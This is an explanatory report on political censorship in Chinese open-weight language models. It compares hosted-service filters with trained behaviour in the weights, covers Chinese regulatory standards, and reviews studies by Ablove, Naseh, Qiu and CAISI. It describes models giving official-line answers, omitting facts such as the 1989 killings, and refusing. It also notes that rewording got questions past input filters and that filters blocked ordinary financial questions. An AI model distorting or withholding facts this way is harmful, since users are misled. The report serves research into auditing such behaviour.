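# Shallow and deep political censorship in open-weight Chinese language models

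## What do shallow and deep censorship mean in a model that anyone can download?

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for anyone to download and run. Many of these models avoid or distort subjects that the Chinese state treats as sensitive, including the protests of 1989 and the status of Taiwan. How deep this behaviour goes matters to people who use the models outside China or build products on them. It might disappear when they run a model outside the company's own app, switch languages or retrain the model a little, or it might persist through all of these changes.

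A full answer to the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" includes the army's killing of protesters in Beijing. Someone who asks a Chinese chatbot may see an answer appear and then an error message replace it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five such chatbots in March 2025 and saw some of them generate part or all of an answer before replacing it (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*). When this happens, the model has answered, and separate software, called a service filter, has deleted what it wrote.

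When a person downloads the model and runs it at home, there is no service filter. The model may answer the question, or it may still openly decline, which is a refusal. It may give an official-line answer, which states the Chinese government's position instead of the information. It may also write at length about the students' demands but leave out the deaths, which is an omission.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a refusal and an answer that follows the official line, both from R1, a DeepSeek model of January 2025 that normally writes out its reasoning before it replies. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 left the reasoning empty and apologized that it could not answer. When asked about the background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and that reunification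 would surely come.

### Where censorship can enter

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Developers set these numbers in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and acquires most of its factual knowledge. In post-training, developers first train it on examples of instructions and good replies, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, to shape how it responds and which requests it declines.

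Censorship can be introduced during pre-training or in later training. A developer can remove accounts of 1989 from the pre-training text, so that the model learns little about the events, or keep the accounts and later reward refusals, so that the model learns about the events but doesn't include them in its answers. The two models may look much the same to a user who asks one question and gets no useful answer.

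A company can release a finished model in two ways. It can host the model on its own computers and offer it through an app, a website or a programming interface (API), where it can put filters around the model. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights, so that users can run the model on their own machines and retrain it. Those users do not necessarily get the training data, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, so outsiders usually have to infer from a model's behaviour what its developer removed or rewarded. A company's hosted and open-weight models are not always the same. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights.

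In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek made and released several smaller models this way, with R1 as the teacher. The student starts from its own base model, which is already trained, and the developer copies no weights from the teacher. Anything the student picks up from the teacher therefore comes through the training data the teacher generated.

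Trained censorship is the avoidance or distortion of political subjects that remains when someone runs the weights without any service filter. The term applies whether or not the developer intended it. It excludes refusals that nearly every model shares, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb. Naseh and colleagues make this distinction by comparing R1 with reference models such as OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama. They call it "local censorship" when R1 withholds an answer that the reference models give, and "global censorship" when all of them refuse.

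### Four senses of depth

Depth can refer to whether the censorship is in the hosted service or in the model itself. Putting the same questions to the service and to the downloaded model helps distinguish the two. If the service blocks questions that the downloaded model answers, the censorship is shallow in this sense, and anyone with enough hardware can avoid it by running the model themselves. If the downloaded model refuses too, the censorship is deep. The comparison is imperfect because a hosted service may run a different version of the model, add web search, or place hidden instructions before the user's question. A refusal on the company's website isn't enough to show where the censorship is, because a filter and a model can produce the same wording.

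Depth can also mean how generally the censorship applies. To measure this, the tester asks about the same event in Chinese and English, bluntly and politely, and as a direct question or a request to translate, summarise or write a story. Censorship is shallow if it appears only when an English question contains the word "Tiananmen", even if it sits in the weights, and deep if it affects answers on the subject in every language and task. A model with poor Swahili will write thin answers about any massacre in Swahili, so as a control the tester also has to ask about a comparable event that is not politically sensitive in China, and put both questions to a non-Chinese model.

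A model that leaves facts out of an answer may be withholding them or may never have had them. To find out which, a tester looks for conditions under which the same weights produce the missing facts. If accurate details come out, and neither the question nor any added training supplied them, the model already had them, and the censorship is shallow in this sense because it hides the knowledge without removing it. If no details come out, the facts may be absent, or the tester may not have found the right conditions. Asking the model to summarise a newspaper article about 1989 doesn't test its knowledge, since the article supplies the facts.

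Persistence is how well the censorship survives changes to the model. Users of open weights constantly train models further, store the weights at lower numerical precision to run them on cheaper hardware (quantisation), and use a model's outputs to train other models, called students (distillation). Censorship can survive one kind of change but not another, so testers need to check each kind separately. They must measure both censorship and general ability before and after the change, because a damaged model may stop refusing only because it can no longer give sensible replies. For distillation, they should compare the student with its own base model before the training, since that model may already have had similar or different response habits.

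A hypothetical tester downloads two models that illustrate how these senses differ. Model A's developer left accounts of the 1989 killings in the pre-training text and then rewarded refusals. Model B's developer removed every such account from the pre-training text and trained no refusals.

| Test | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no service filter | Refuses | Describes a student protest that came to an end; no deaths |
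| Other languages and wordings | Refuses in Chinese and English, answers when the question is part of a history quiz | The same gap everywhere |
| Further training on material unrelated to 1989 | Refusals fade; correct dates and places appear | No change |
| Share of replies that count as refusals | Close to all | None |

Model A's censorship is deep in location but shallow in generality, knowledge and persistence. Model B's censorship is deep in location, generality and knowledge. It also persists through unrelated further training, though anyone can supply the missing knowledge by training the model on a good history of 1989. A study that measures censorship by counting refusals would still classify A as heavily censored and B as uncensored.

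Distillation could reverse the order again. If a developer distils A and B into students whose base model was trained on accounts of the killings, A's student may learn to refuse. B's student has no refusals to imitate, so it may well keep what its base model learned, unless training on B's bland accounts of the protest replaces that knowledge.

### What Chinese rules demand

Chinese regulation gives developers reasons to censor both inside the model and around it. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China (Article 2). Article 4 requires these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits, among other things, content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines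 national unity and social stability. Article 14 requires providers who discover illegal content to stop or remove it and to correct the fault through measures such as further training of the model. Under Article 17, providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, sets numerical limits on bad answers, which the Measures do not. The document, from the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), specifies how providers should assess a service when they file it.

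The provider builds two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first holds questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of 17 risks, from incitement to subvert state power to discrimination by age. The second holds questions that it should not refuse, including ordinary ones about China's system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second. A third bank of at least 2,000 questions tests the content of the model's answers. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, 90% must contain none of 31 listed risks.

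These figures carried over into the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were among the organisations that drafted it. The 90% threshold is in the main text, while the 95% and 5% figures are in an annex marked "for reference". The most important passage for the question of depth is a short note, already present in TC260-003, which defines model-generated content as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. A filter therefore cannot bring a failing model up to the 90% threshold. The standard also requires providers to screen what users type, using keywords and classification models, so compliance takes both some censorship in the model and a filter in the service.

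Two revisions go further in the same direction. TC260-003 listed the duty to refuse extreme questions among the rules for serving users, but GB/T 45654 lists it among the rules for model output. Its annex also adds to the 2024 text a condition that the question banks cover every language the service supports, such as Chinese and English.

The rules also cover what a model learns. Both documents bar any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content, and TC260 also barred the use of information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Strict compliance would keep a good deal of writing about 1989 out of pre-training. Developers may not comply strictly, however, and the translators of GB/T 45654 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it unclear how enforceable its more stringent demands are.

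Neither document mentions 1989 or lists forbidden events. Each provider writes its own questions and is supposed to update them monthly, so two companies can pass with different ideas of what to refuse. Although the drafters do not spell this out, the cap on refusals means that a model that declined everything about Chinese politics and history would risk failing the second bank. An answer that follows the official line is safe on that bank because it is not a refusal, and it is likely to pass the content test too.

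All of these duties apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, although Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* warned that a broad reading of who counts as the domestic public could make the limits of the exemption unclear. Article 20 covers services offered to the mainland from abroad and allows the authorities to take technical measures against them. A firm in Berlin that downloads a Qwen model and serves German customers offers no service to the mainland public, so on the wording of the Measures it has no duty to censor.

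Published weights can still contain the censorship. If a developer trains one model for its Chinese service and publishes the same weights abroad, it also publishes the changes it made to comply. Developers have a second incentive to censor the weights they publish, because TC260 told providers who build on another company's model to use one that the authorities have on file. An open-weight model that cannot pass the tests is therefore of little use to Chinese businesses with public products. These are inferences from incentives. The Measures and the two standards contain no rule on publishing weights, so they do not require a developer to release the version it runs in China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves at release", but he gives no measurements.

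Newer Chinese rules do address technology that leaves the country. Since 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce has required companies to register exports of listed AI technologies. It has also proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of the largest models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives the proposed thresholds: 10^26 computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on some public evaluation. None of these thresholds concerns political content. Technology already released as open source would be exempt from the controls, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which still described the licensing scheme as a proposal on 3 December.

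## How much of the censorship sits in the hosted service rather than in the model?

Chinese standards require a model to pass a content test on its own and also require a filter around it, so censorship in an official app may come from either one. Users often can't tell which from what they see on the screen. To find out, Ablove and colleagues read the traffic between the companies' servers and the user's browser.

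The researchers tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok), Kimi (from the start-up Moonshot AI) and Alibaba's Qwen, all with web search switched on. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for 240 in total. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed every question into every service five times, letter by letter as a person would, and opened a new chat each time so that earlier questions could not affect the answer. The team's own software intercepted and decrypted the traffic between browser and server and recorded everything the server sent, including text that vanished from the screen a moment later.

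### Where the filters act

After a user sends a question, the service may search the web. The server then sends the model's answer to the browser in small pieces as the model writes it. The team found filters that act before, between and during these steps.

An input block stops the question before the model searches or writes anything. Qwen's server rejected the request, while DeepSeek and Kimi sent a content-filter error where the answer would have started. DeepSeek's page showed no warning, so a user could not tell the block from a refusal by the model without inspecting the network traffic.

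DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped later, after the search results had reached the user's machine but before the first word of an answer. Conference slides from the Censored Planet Lab give an example in which the question was about mass surveillance in China. The user saw only a content warning, but the browser had received links to Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review*.

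In an output block, the filter scans the answer as the model generates it, and the server sends a stop signal if the filter finds something objectionable. The web page then replaces the text with an error message, although the browser has already received the answer's text up to that point. When the team asked Qwen who leads China, the browser received two complete sentences naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw a warning about inappropriate content. Before a block, DeepSeek and Qwen sent on average almost as much text as in a normal answer. Kimi cut its answers off earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

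### How often the filters act

| Service | Questions blocked at least once in five runs (of 240) | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Input (89%) |

These totals count a question as blocked if the service blocked it even once. Each service received 1,200 attempts, and DeepSeek blocked 230 of its own, or 19%. The chance that DeepSeek would block one of these questions on a single attempt was therefore about half the 37% figure. Baidu-Chat blocked 42% of attempts and Kimi blocked 32%.

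Baidu-Chat's figures are less certain than the others because, unlike DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, the service does not label blocked output in its network traffic. The researchers inferred most of its blocks from answers that arrived in full but appeared cut short in the browser. They ruled out a slow browser as the cause because the same questions repeatedly produced the effect.

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input once, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked the Chinese versions of two questions, one about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June. In trials the month before in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, these four services also enforced their input blocks consistently across locations. Every question blocked at this stage contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself.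 Keyword lists behave this way, and Chinese chat apps and search engines have used them for years.

Output blocking was inconsistent from run to run. The team found 349 cases in which one of the five services blocked its output for a question at least once, but the block recurred in all five runs in only 29 of them. (The paper's breakdown by service adds up to 32, a discrepancy too small to matter.) This is probably because the filter checks the generated text, which varies somewhat between runs. Blocking was consistent when a sensitive name or subject was hard to avoid. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in every language. Baidu-Chat was just as consistent in blocking its answer to a question about sources of tension between the United States and China, which prompts discussion of the South China Sea.

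### What an output block shows about the model

If a model refuses, the filter has only an apology to scan, and the apologies in this study reached the user. An output block is therefore direct evidence that the model did not refuse.

DeepSeek and Kimi deleted answers to most of the questions they blocked. DeepSeek did so in at least one run for 70 of its 88 blocked questions, and Kimi for 82 of 117. (One sentence in the paper lists DeepSeek's 70 questions under input blocking, but it also gives 143 blocks for them, which matches the 62% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks that the paper assigns to output.) The share is lower for Qwen, whose filter stopped 33 of its 62 blocked questions at input.

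However, the deleted answers may not have been frank. DeepSeek's filter could react to Xi Jinping's name in a bland sentence, so some answers may have followed the official line and still contained a forbidden word. The team did not grade them for accuracy or missing facts. Because search was on, the model may also have taken its facts from pages the service had just fetched, so even a frank answer does not prove that the knowledge was in the weights.

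Input blocks give no information about the model, because it never receives the blocked question, and they fall on the subjects where its behaviour would be most interesting. If the filter blocks every question about 1989, a model trained to refuse them looks the same from outside as one that would have answered. The team got each of these questions past the input filters by rewording it, but rewording can also weaken a trained refusal, so that success is poor evidence of what the model would have done with the original.

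Some refusals came from the models. The team noted 57 in 6,000 attempts, 36 of them from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's apology matches word for word the one that R1 gives when it runs outside DeepSeek's service. None of these refusals was consistent across runs. On average, a question that was refused at least once was refused in three runs out of five. Qwen's answers also varied when it was asked in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. In one run it called the change a normal rotation of officials, and in the other four it cited his dismissal and reports of an affair.

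The models refused 57 times, while their services blocked well over a thousand attempts, but this comparison overstates how free the models are. It leaves out whatever they would have refused if the input filters had not blocked it first, and it counts every official-line answer and omission as a success. Doubao's 14 blocked questions, for example, might reflect a lenient filter or a model that seldom writes anything a strict filter would catch, and we cannot tell which from the traffic.

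### The same model inside and outside the service

Ablove and colleagues did not test downloaded copies of the models, so they could not directly compare the hosted service with the weights. Naseh and colleagues came closer to that comparison with QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba. They gave a local copy the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored, and it clearly refused 13 of them (0.13%), mostly prompts about Tiananmen. They found the same model "significantly stricter" on Alibaba's website.

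The paper counts the local model's refusals on a fixed set of prompts, but for the website it gives neither a rate nor the number of prompts tried, so the size of the gap is unknown. It is still believable that the website is stricter, because a local model that refuses one prompt in 770 is unlikely to be the stricter of the two. The 13 refusals include only clear ones, so the figure does not rule out official-line answers from the local copy.

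DeepSeek's models do not fit the same pattern. R1 censors heavily with no service around it, and DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the DeepSeek service in the traffic study, censors less. When Naseh and colleagues ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud with the same 10,030 prompts, it gave official-line answers to 12.9% and refused 0.5%. These figures can't be subtracted from the 37% of questions that DeepSeek's service blocked, because one team used prompts that R1 was known to censor and the other used questions chosen by experts. But they show that V3 kept some of its censorship when another company hosted it, and that most of what remained took the form of official-line answers, which a count of blocked questions would miss.

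The press and individual users also made comparisons, which are anecdotal but useful. The blogger behind Interconnected asked DeepSeek and Qwen one question about 1989 and another about whether Xi Jinping is a good president. The blogger used the models on a laptop, through the companies' official services, and through Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France.

| Where the model ran | DeepSeek | Qwen |
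|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Answered both | Answered both |
| Nebius | Refused on 1989; answered on Xi in the style of state media | Answered both |
| Official service | Declined both | Answered on 1989; error message on Xi |

The blog's author concluded that the censorship happens in the cloud layer. The Qwen results fit that conclusion, but the DeepSeek results don't, because the model also refused on Nebius, which is not DeepSeek's service. A difference in model versions is a likelier explanation. The laptop ran DeepSeek-V2, an older model, so it may well have been running different weights from the two clouds. The author described the test as unsystematic and done in under an hour, and each cell of the table rests on one question about each subject.

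Meyer's 2025 *Fortune* article, *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported a similar contrast. On DeepSeek's website and app, R1 began to type out an account of the 1989 massacre and then deleted it. A small version running on a MacBook answered questions about the massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs. It declined to say whether Xi had done anything bad, but answered the same question about Donald Trump. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* relays a contrary report from a user on X, whose local copy of DeepSeek repeated propaganda. Both reports can be true if the two people were running different models, which can easily happen by accident.

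### What else differs between an app and a download

The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and does not fit on a consumer laptop. A laptop can run one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and people who say they run DeepSeek-R1 at home usually mean one of these, because their names also begin with "DeepSeek-R1". The eight-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is Meta's Llama with this further training, so Meyer was comparing a Chinese model behind a filter with a retrained American model that had no filter. These small models rarely censor, so the difference in such a comparison comes from the weights and is wrongly attributed to the missing filter.

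Even when a downloaded model and a hosted one share a name, they may be different versions. Companies update their hosted models often, and Ablove and colleagues noted that all five services had changed in some way between January 2025 and the completion of their paper. A tester who downloads a model in March and tries the app in June may be comparing models from two different rounds of training.

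Hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, are harder to control for. An app's system prompt might include an instruction to avoid politics, while a downloaded copy of the model runs without a system prompt unless the user adds one. If the model refuses because of that instruction, it generates the refusal itself, without triggering a filter. Traffic analysis would attribute that refusal to the model, even though it disappears when someone runs the weights locally without the prompt. Some of the 57 refusals in the traffic study could be of this type.

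Web search also affects whether answers get through, at least on some services. DeepSeek delivered an answer in 22% of cases when it completed a search and 88% when it skipped one. It blocked 28 of the 33 cases where the search results included a Wikipedia page. Foreign sources probably add names and events that the model would otherwise have left out, and the filter then catches them. Part of the gap may also arise because the service decides when to search and may do so for more sensitive questions. Qwen went slightly the other way, with 95% of answers delivered after a search and 80% without one. A laptop copy with no search tool avoids the effects of search, so it can look less censored than the app for a reason unrelated to training.

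A comparison without these problems would use the same version of the weights, the same system prompt or none, and no search, and would ask each question several times in both places. None of the 2025 tests meets all these conditions.

### Tests from 2026

No one appears to have repeated the traffic study on the services as they stand in 2026. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a finance paper, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), which tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about company annual reports, for example about a firm's total revenue or its business segments. For each question, a program picked five passages from the report and sent them with the question to every model.

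Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in April 2026, refused 20 of the questions as "high risk" when Spörer used Moonshot's own API. It answered all 20 when he sent identical requests, including the supporting text, through NanoGPT, an intermediary that passes them on to the same Moonshot system. As far as Spörer could tell, the model was also the same, and only the route changed. Retrying refused questions once would produce some answers by chance, but probably not 20 out of 20, especially if Moonshot's input filter is as consistent as it was in 2025.

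The pattern of refusals also suggests a filter. Eight of the 20 questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose report quotes a speech by Xi. Four concerned an industrial bank owned by the Chinese state, and two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The other six were about Nintendo, and Spörer found nothing political in its report. DeepSeek's API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for the same five Moutai questions whether the model was R1, V3.1 or V3.2. Such exact agreement would be unlikely if the refusals came from three models with different weights, but it would be expected from a single filter in front of all three.

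Kimi refused 20 questions, or 0.7% of the total, but none of the questions were political, so the rate is a poor guide to political use. The test does show that a filter can cause refusals where the model behind it would have answered. It also casts doubt on reports that some models never refuse. GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 refused nothing in Spörer's test, but he reached all three through intermediaries, so he cannot say what their makers' own APIs would have blocked.

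Using an intermediary does not guarantee that a request avoids filtering, either. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in Chinese and English through OpenRouter, the same intermediary that Spörer used for Qwen3-Max. This time Qwen3-Max failed every question in both languages, and Ko attributes the error codes it returned to filtering on the server. An error code counts as a failure, just as an answer calling Taiwan a province of China does, so the score of zero out of ten reflects the service and the model together. Alibaba has not published this model's weights, so outsiders cannot test it without the service.

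The experiments in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) could not separate the effects of the hosted service's filter from those of the model's weights either. They varied only the political subject of a request, and the resulting gap in refusals appeared among open-weight models too.

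## How heavily do the released weights censor, and why do the counts differ?

Even without a service filter, R1 censors its answers to nearly every question about subjects that the Chinese authorities suppress. Published censorship rates for the model include 1.9% and 100%. They differ because researchers chose their questions in different ways and counted different things as censorship.

### How Naseh and colleagues chose their prompts

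Naseh and colleagues wanted prompts that R1 censors but other models answer. They first examined a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and found that o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, censored about 83% of them too. Many of these prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting, so a refusal was weak evidence of political censorship.

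They took the subjects for a new set from China Digital Times, a bilingual news organisation that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They compiled a long list of sensitive keywords from 1,965 archived articles and other material on the site, then used ChatGPT to reduce the list to 96 categories. These cover individuals such as Xi Jinping, events such as the Tiananmen protests, and broader subjects such as Taiwan.

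GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote 1,164 questions: ten about each person, 14 about each event and 20 about each of the remaining categories. The researchers added questions that people had asked online, which they extracted from about 85 million Twitter posts and about 85 million Reddit posts.

The researchers then gave each prompt to o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and dropped it if any of the three flagged it as unsafe or harmful. They gave the remaining prompts to R1 and kept only those it censored. This left 10,030 English prompts, about 45% from Reddit, 45% from Twitter and 10% from GPT-4o.

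This set contains only questions that R1 censored, so R1's censorship rate on it is 100% by construction and can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors. The set is good for studying what R1's censored answers look like, and for checking whether the censorship disappears when the language or wording changes. For GPT-4o's questions, the published figures allow a rough estimate of the rate. About 1,033 of the 1,164 ended up in the set, so R1 censored at least 89% of them.

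### A test without that selection

To compare subjects fairly, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, 2,880 in all. They kept every question whether or not R1 censored it, so the results show how often R1 censored the questions in each category.

R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories, and more than 90% of the questions in 86 categories, including those 66. The researchers single out three categories with lower rates: the Dalai Lama (77%); smog and the case of Lei Yang, a man who died in police custody in 2016 (73%); and the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine (67%). With only 30 questions per category, the differences among these three could be due to chance. If no category scored below the Great Leap Forward, R1 censored at least 95% of the 2,880 questions overall.

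That figure covers subjects on which China already deletes articles, so R1 should not be expected to censor anywhere near as much on Chinese cooking or railway timetables. The researchers also report no results from American models on these 2,880 questions, so a few may be ones that any model would decline. The number is probably small, because R1 rarely declines openly. Most of its censored answers in the larger set recited the government's position, and there is no reason to expect that from an American model.

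### One set of answers, two rates

Of R1's censored answers to the 10,030 prompts, 97.3% gave the official line and 2.7% were refusals. Refusals made up 7.8% of the censored answers to questions written by GPT-4o, but only 1.0% of those to Twitter posts. Testing only with model-written questions would therefore produce more open refusals than testing with questions from real people.

Naseh and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on the same prompts and counted 1,296 answers that followed the official line and 48 refusals, most of them about Tiananmen. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and used it in making R1.

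| What counts as censorship | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 2.7% (about 270) | 0.5% (48) |
| Refusals and official-line answers | 100% (by construction) | 13.4% (1,344) |

The same V3 answers give a rate 28 times higher under the second definition than under the first. The 0.13% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B on these prompts is also a rate of clear refusals, so it is comparable to V3's 0.5%, not to V3's 13.4%.

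The comparison between R1 and V3 has a further problem, because the prompts were selected based on R1's own behaviour. In an invented example, R1 censors 800 of 1,000 questions, V3 censors 600, and both censor 500 of the same questions. On the full list, the rates are 80% for R1 and 60% for V3. Keeping only the 800 questions that R1 censors changes the rates to 100% for R1 and 63% for V3. Keeping only the 600 that V3 censors reverses the order, with 83% for R1 and 100% for V3.

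Selection probably explains only a small part of the gap here. R1 answered very few of the balanced questions freely, so there were few that V3 could censor and R1 did not. Even if V3 censored all the questions R1 answered freely and 13.4% of the rest, its overall rate would be under 20%. This assumes that the balanced questions resemble the larger set, most of which came from social media.

Neither row of the table includes omissions. Naseh and colleagues identified censorship in R1 partly by whether the model skipped its reasoning and went straight to a stock answer or an apology. If R1 reasoned at length and then described the 1989 protests without mentioning the deaths, the answer fit neither of their categories. V3 writes no separate reasoning, so they judged its answers alone, looking for template-like praise of China that failed to answer the question accurately.

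### Why an audit of DeepSeek's API found so few blocks

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict these results. They also took their topics from China Digital Times and tested the full R1, but only 12 of their 646 topics (1.9%) produced an error or an empty reply.

The test ran through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025. Each request asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on one topic as a social issue in China. Four topics returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which almost certainly came from the service filter. Spörer later received the same message from DeepSeek's API. Another eight topics returned nothing, and it is unclear why.

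The researchers then checked whether R1's reasoning text and final answer each contained words from the topic. For 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained at least one of those words and the answer contained none. These topics mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. About a quarter of the topics on Chinese history produced an error, a blank or this mismatch between reasoning and answer. None of the topics on technology or the environment did, and neither did the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage.

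Both studies number their types of censorship, but "Type 1" means an answer that repeats the official line in one and an error or blank reply in the other. They would classify the same output from R1 as follows.

| What R1 returns | Naseh and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An error or a blank reply | In neither of their categories | Censored |
| No reasoning, then an official-line answer | Censored | No category for it |
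| Reasoning, then an answer that never names the topic | In neither of their categories | Censored |
| Reasoning, then an answer that names the topic but leaves out key facts | In neither of their categories | Not censored |

The 1.9% is therefore neither a refusal rate nor an overall censorship rate. R1's statement that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times" would pass the keyword test for Taiwan because it contains the word "Taiwan". The 11.1% is also a poor measure of omission. An answer that describes a protest but leaves out the deaths will usually name the protest, and an answer that names nothing might be a refusal, an official-line answer or a change of subject.

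Qiu and colleagues looked for omission more directly in a second comparison. They had DeepSeek-V3 write an answer from R1's reasoning text and treated that as the answer R1 should have given. Then they looked for words that V3 used and R1 did not. On topics about particular events, "transparency" was missing from R1's answer in 52 cases. On broader topics, "government" was missing in 66. R1 more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper.

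This suggests that R1 often leaves out material it has considered, but the method has two weaknesses. V3 received a piece of reasoning instead of the original request, and may have reviewed it as if it were someone's draft. The words most often missing from R1's answers include "review", "dimension", "objective" and "suggestion", which one would expect in a review. V3 also censors some subjects, so the comparison would miss any facts that both models left out. The first problem exaggerates omission and the second hides it, so the word lists don't give a reliable rate of omission.

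The other team's much higher censorship rates came from the full R1, and the distilled models censored well under 1% of the prompts. Qiu and colleagues mistakenly suggested that the rates were higher because the other team had tested stricter, distilled versions of R1.

Even after accounting for their different definitions, the two studies disagree about how often R1 skips its reasoning on sensitive topics. Naseh and colleagues got censored answers with empty reasoning from R1 on nearly every sensitive question. In the API audit, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic in all 634 cases where it replied. Language is an unlikely cause, because R1 also censored Chinese translations of the 10,030 prompts almost every time. Requests to comment on a topic may provoke less censorship than pointed questions, or DeepSeek's API may have run the model with settings that made it reason first. Neither team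 tested these explanations.

### What CAISI measured

The US government has used another measure, the number of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives that models repeat. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, V3.1 and R1-0528, the update of R1 released on 28 May 2025. CAISI reported that these models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

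The test consisted of 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched misleading party talking points in 5% of cases in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

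These percentages are much lower than R1's 95%, partly because they measure talking points rather than whole answers. CAISI describes its score as the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. Suppose a question has eight talking points, and a model gives a short official-line answer that repeats two of them. The score for that question is 25%, while a count of censored answers would count the whole answer as censored. A refusal repeats no talking points, so unless CAISI scores refusals in some other way, a model that refused everything would score 0% and appear independent of the party.

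In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had released the month before. Its answers agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528's, but with only 7% in English. CAISI had expanded both the questions and the list of narratives since its evaluation of V3.1 and warned that scores from the two evaluations were not directly comparable, so the difference between V3.1's 12% and this 26% doesn't show that censorship doubled.

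CAISI has a political role, and the Commerce Secretary introduced the September evaluation by claiming that "American AI dominates", so its choice of narratives deserves scrutiny. But CAISI put the same questions to American models, which gives a baseline that the R1 prompt set lacks. It also described Kimi as relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, which does little to help a case against Chinese models.

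### Do newer releases censor more?

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) writes that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model". The measurements support an increase in DeepSeek's models up to May 2025, at least in Chinese, but do not show a steady rise since then.

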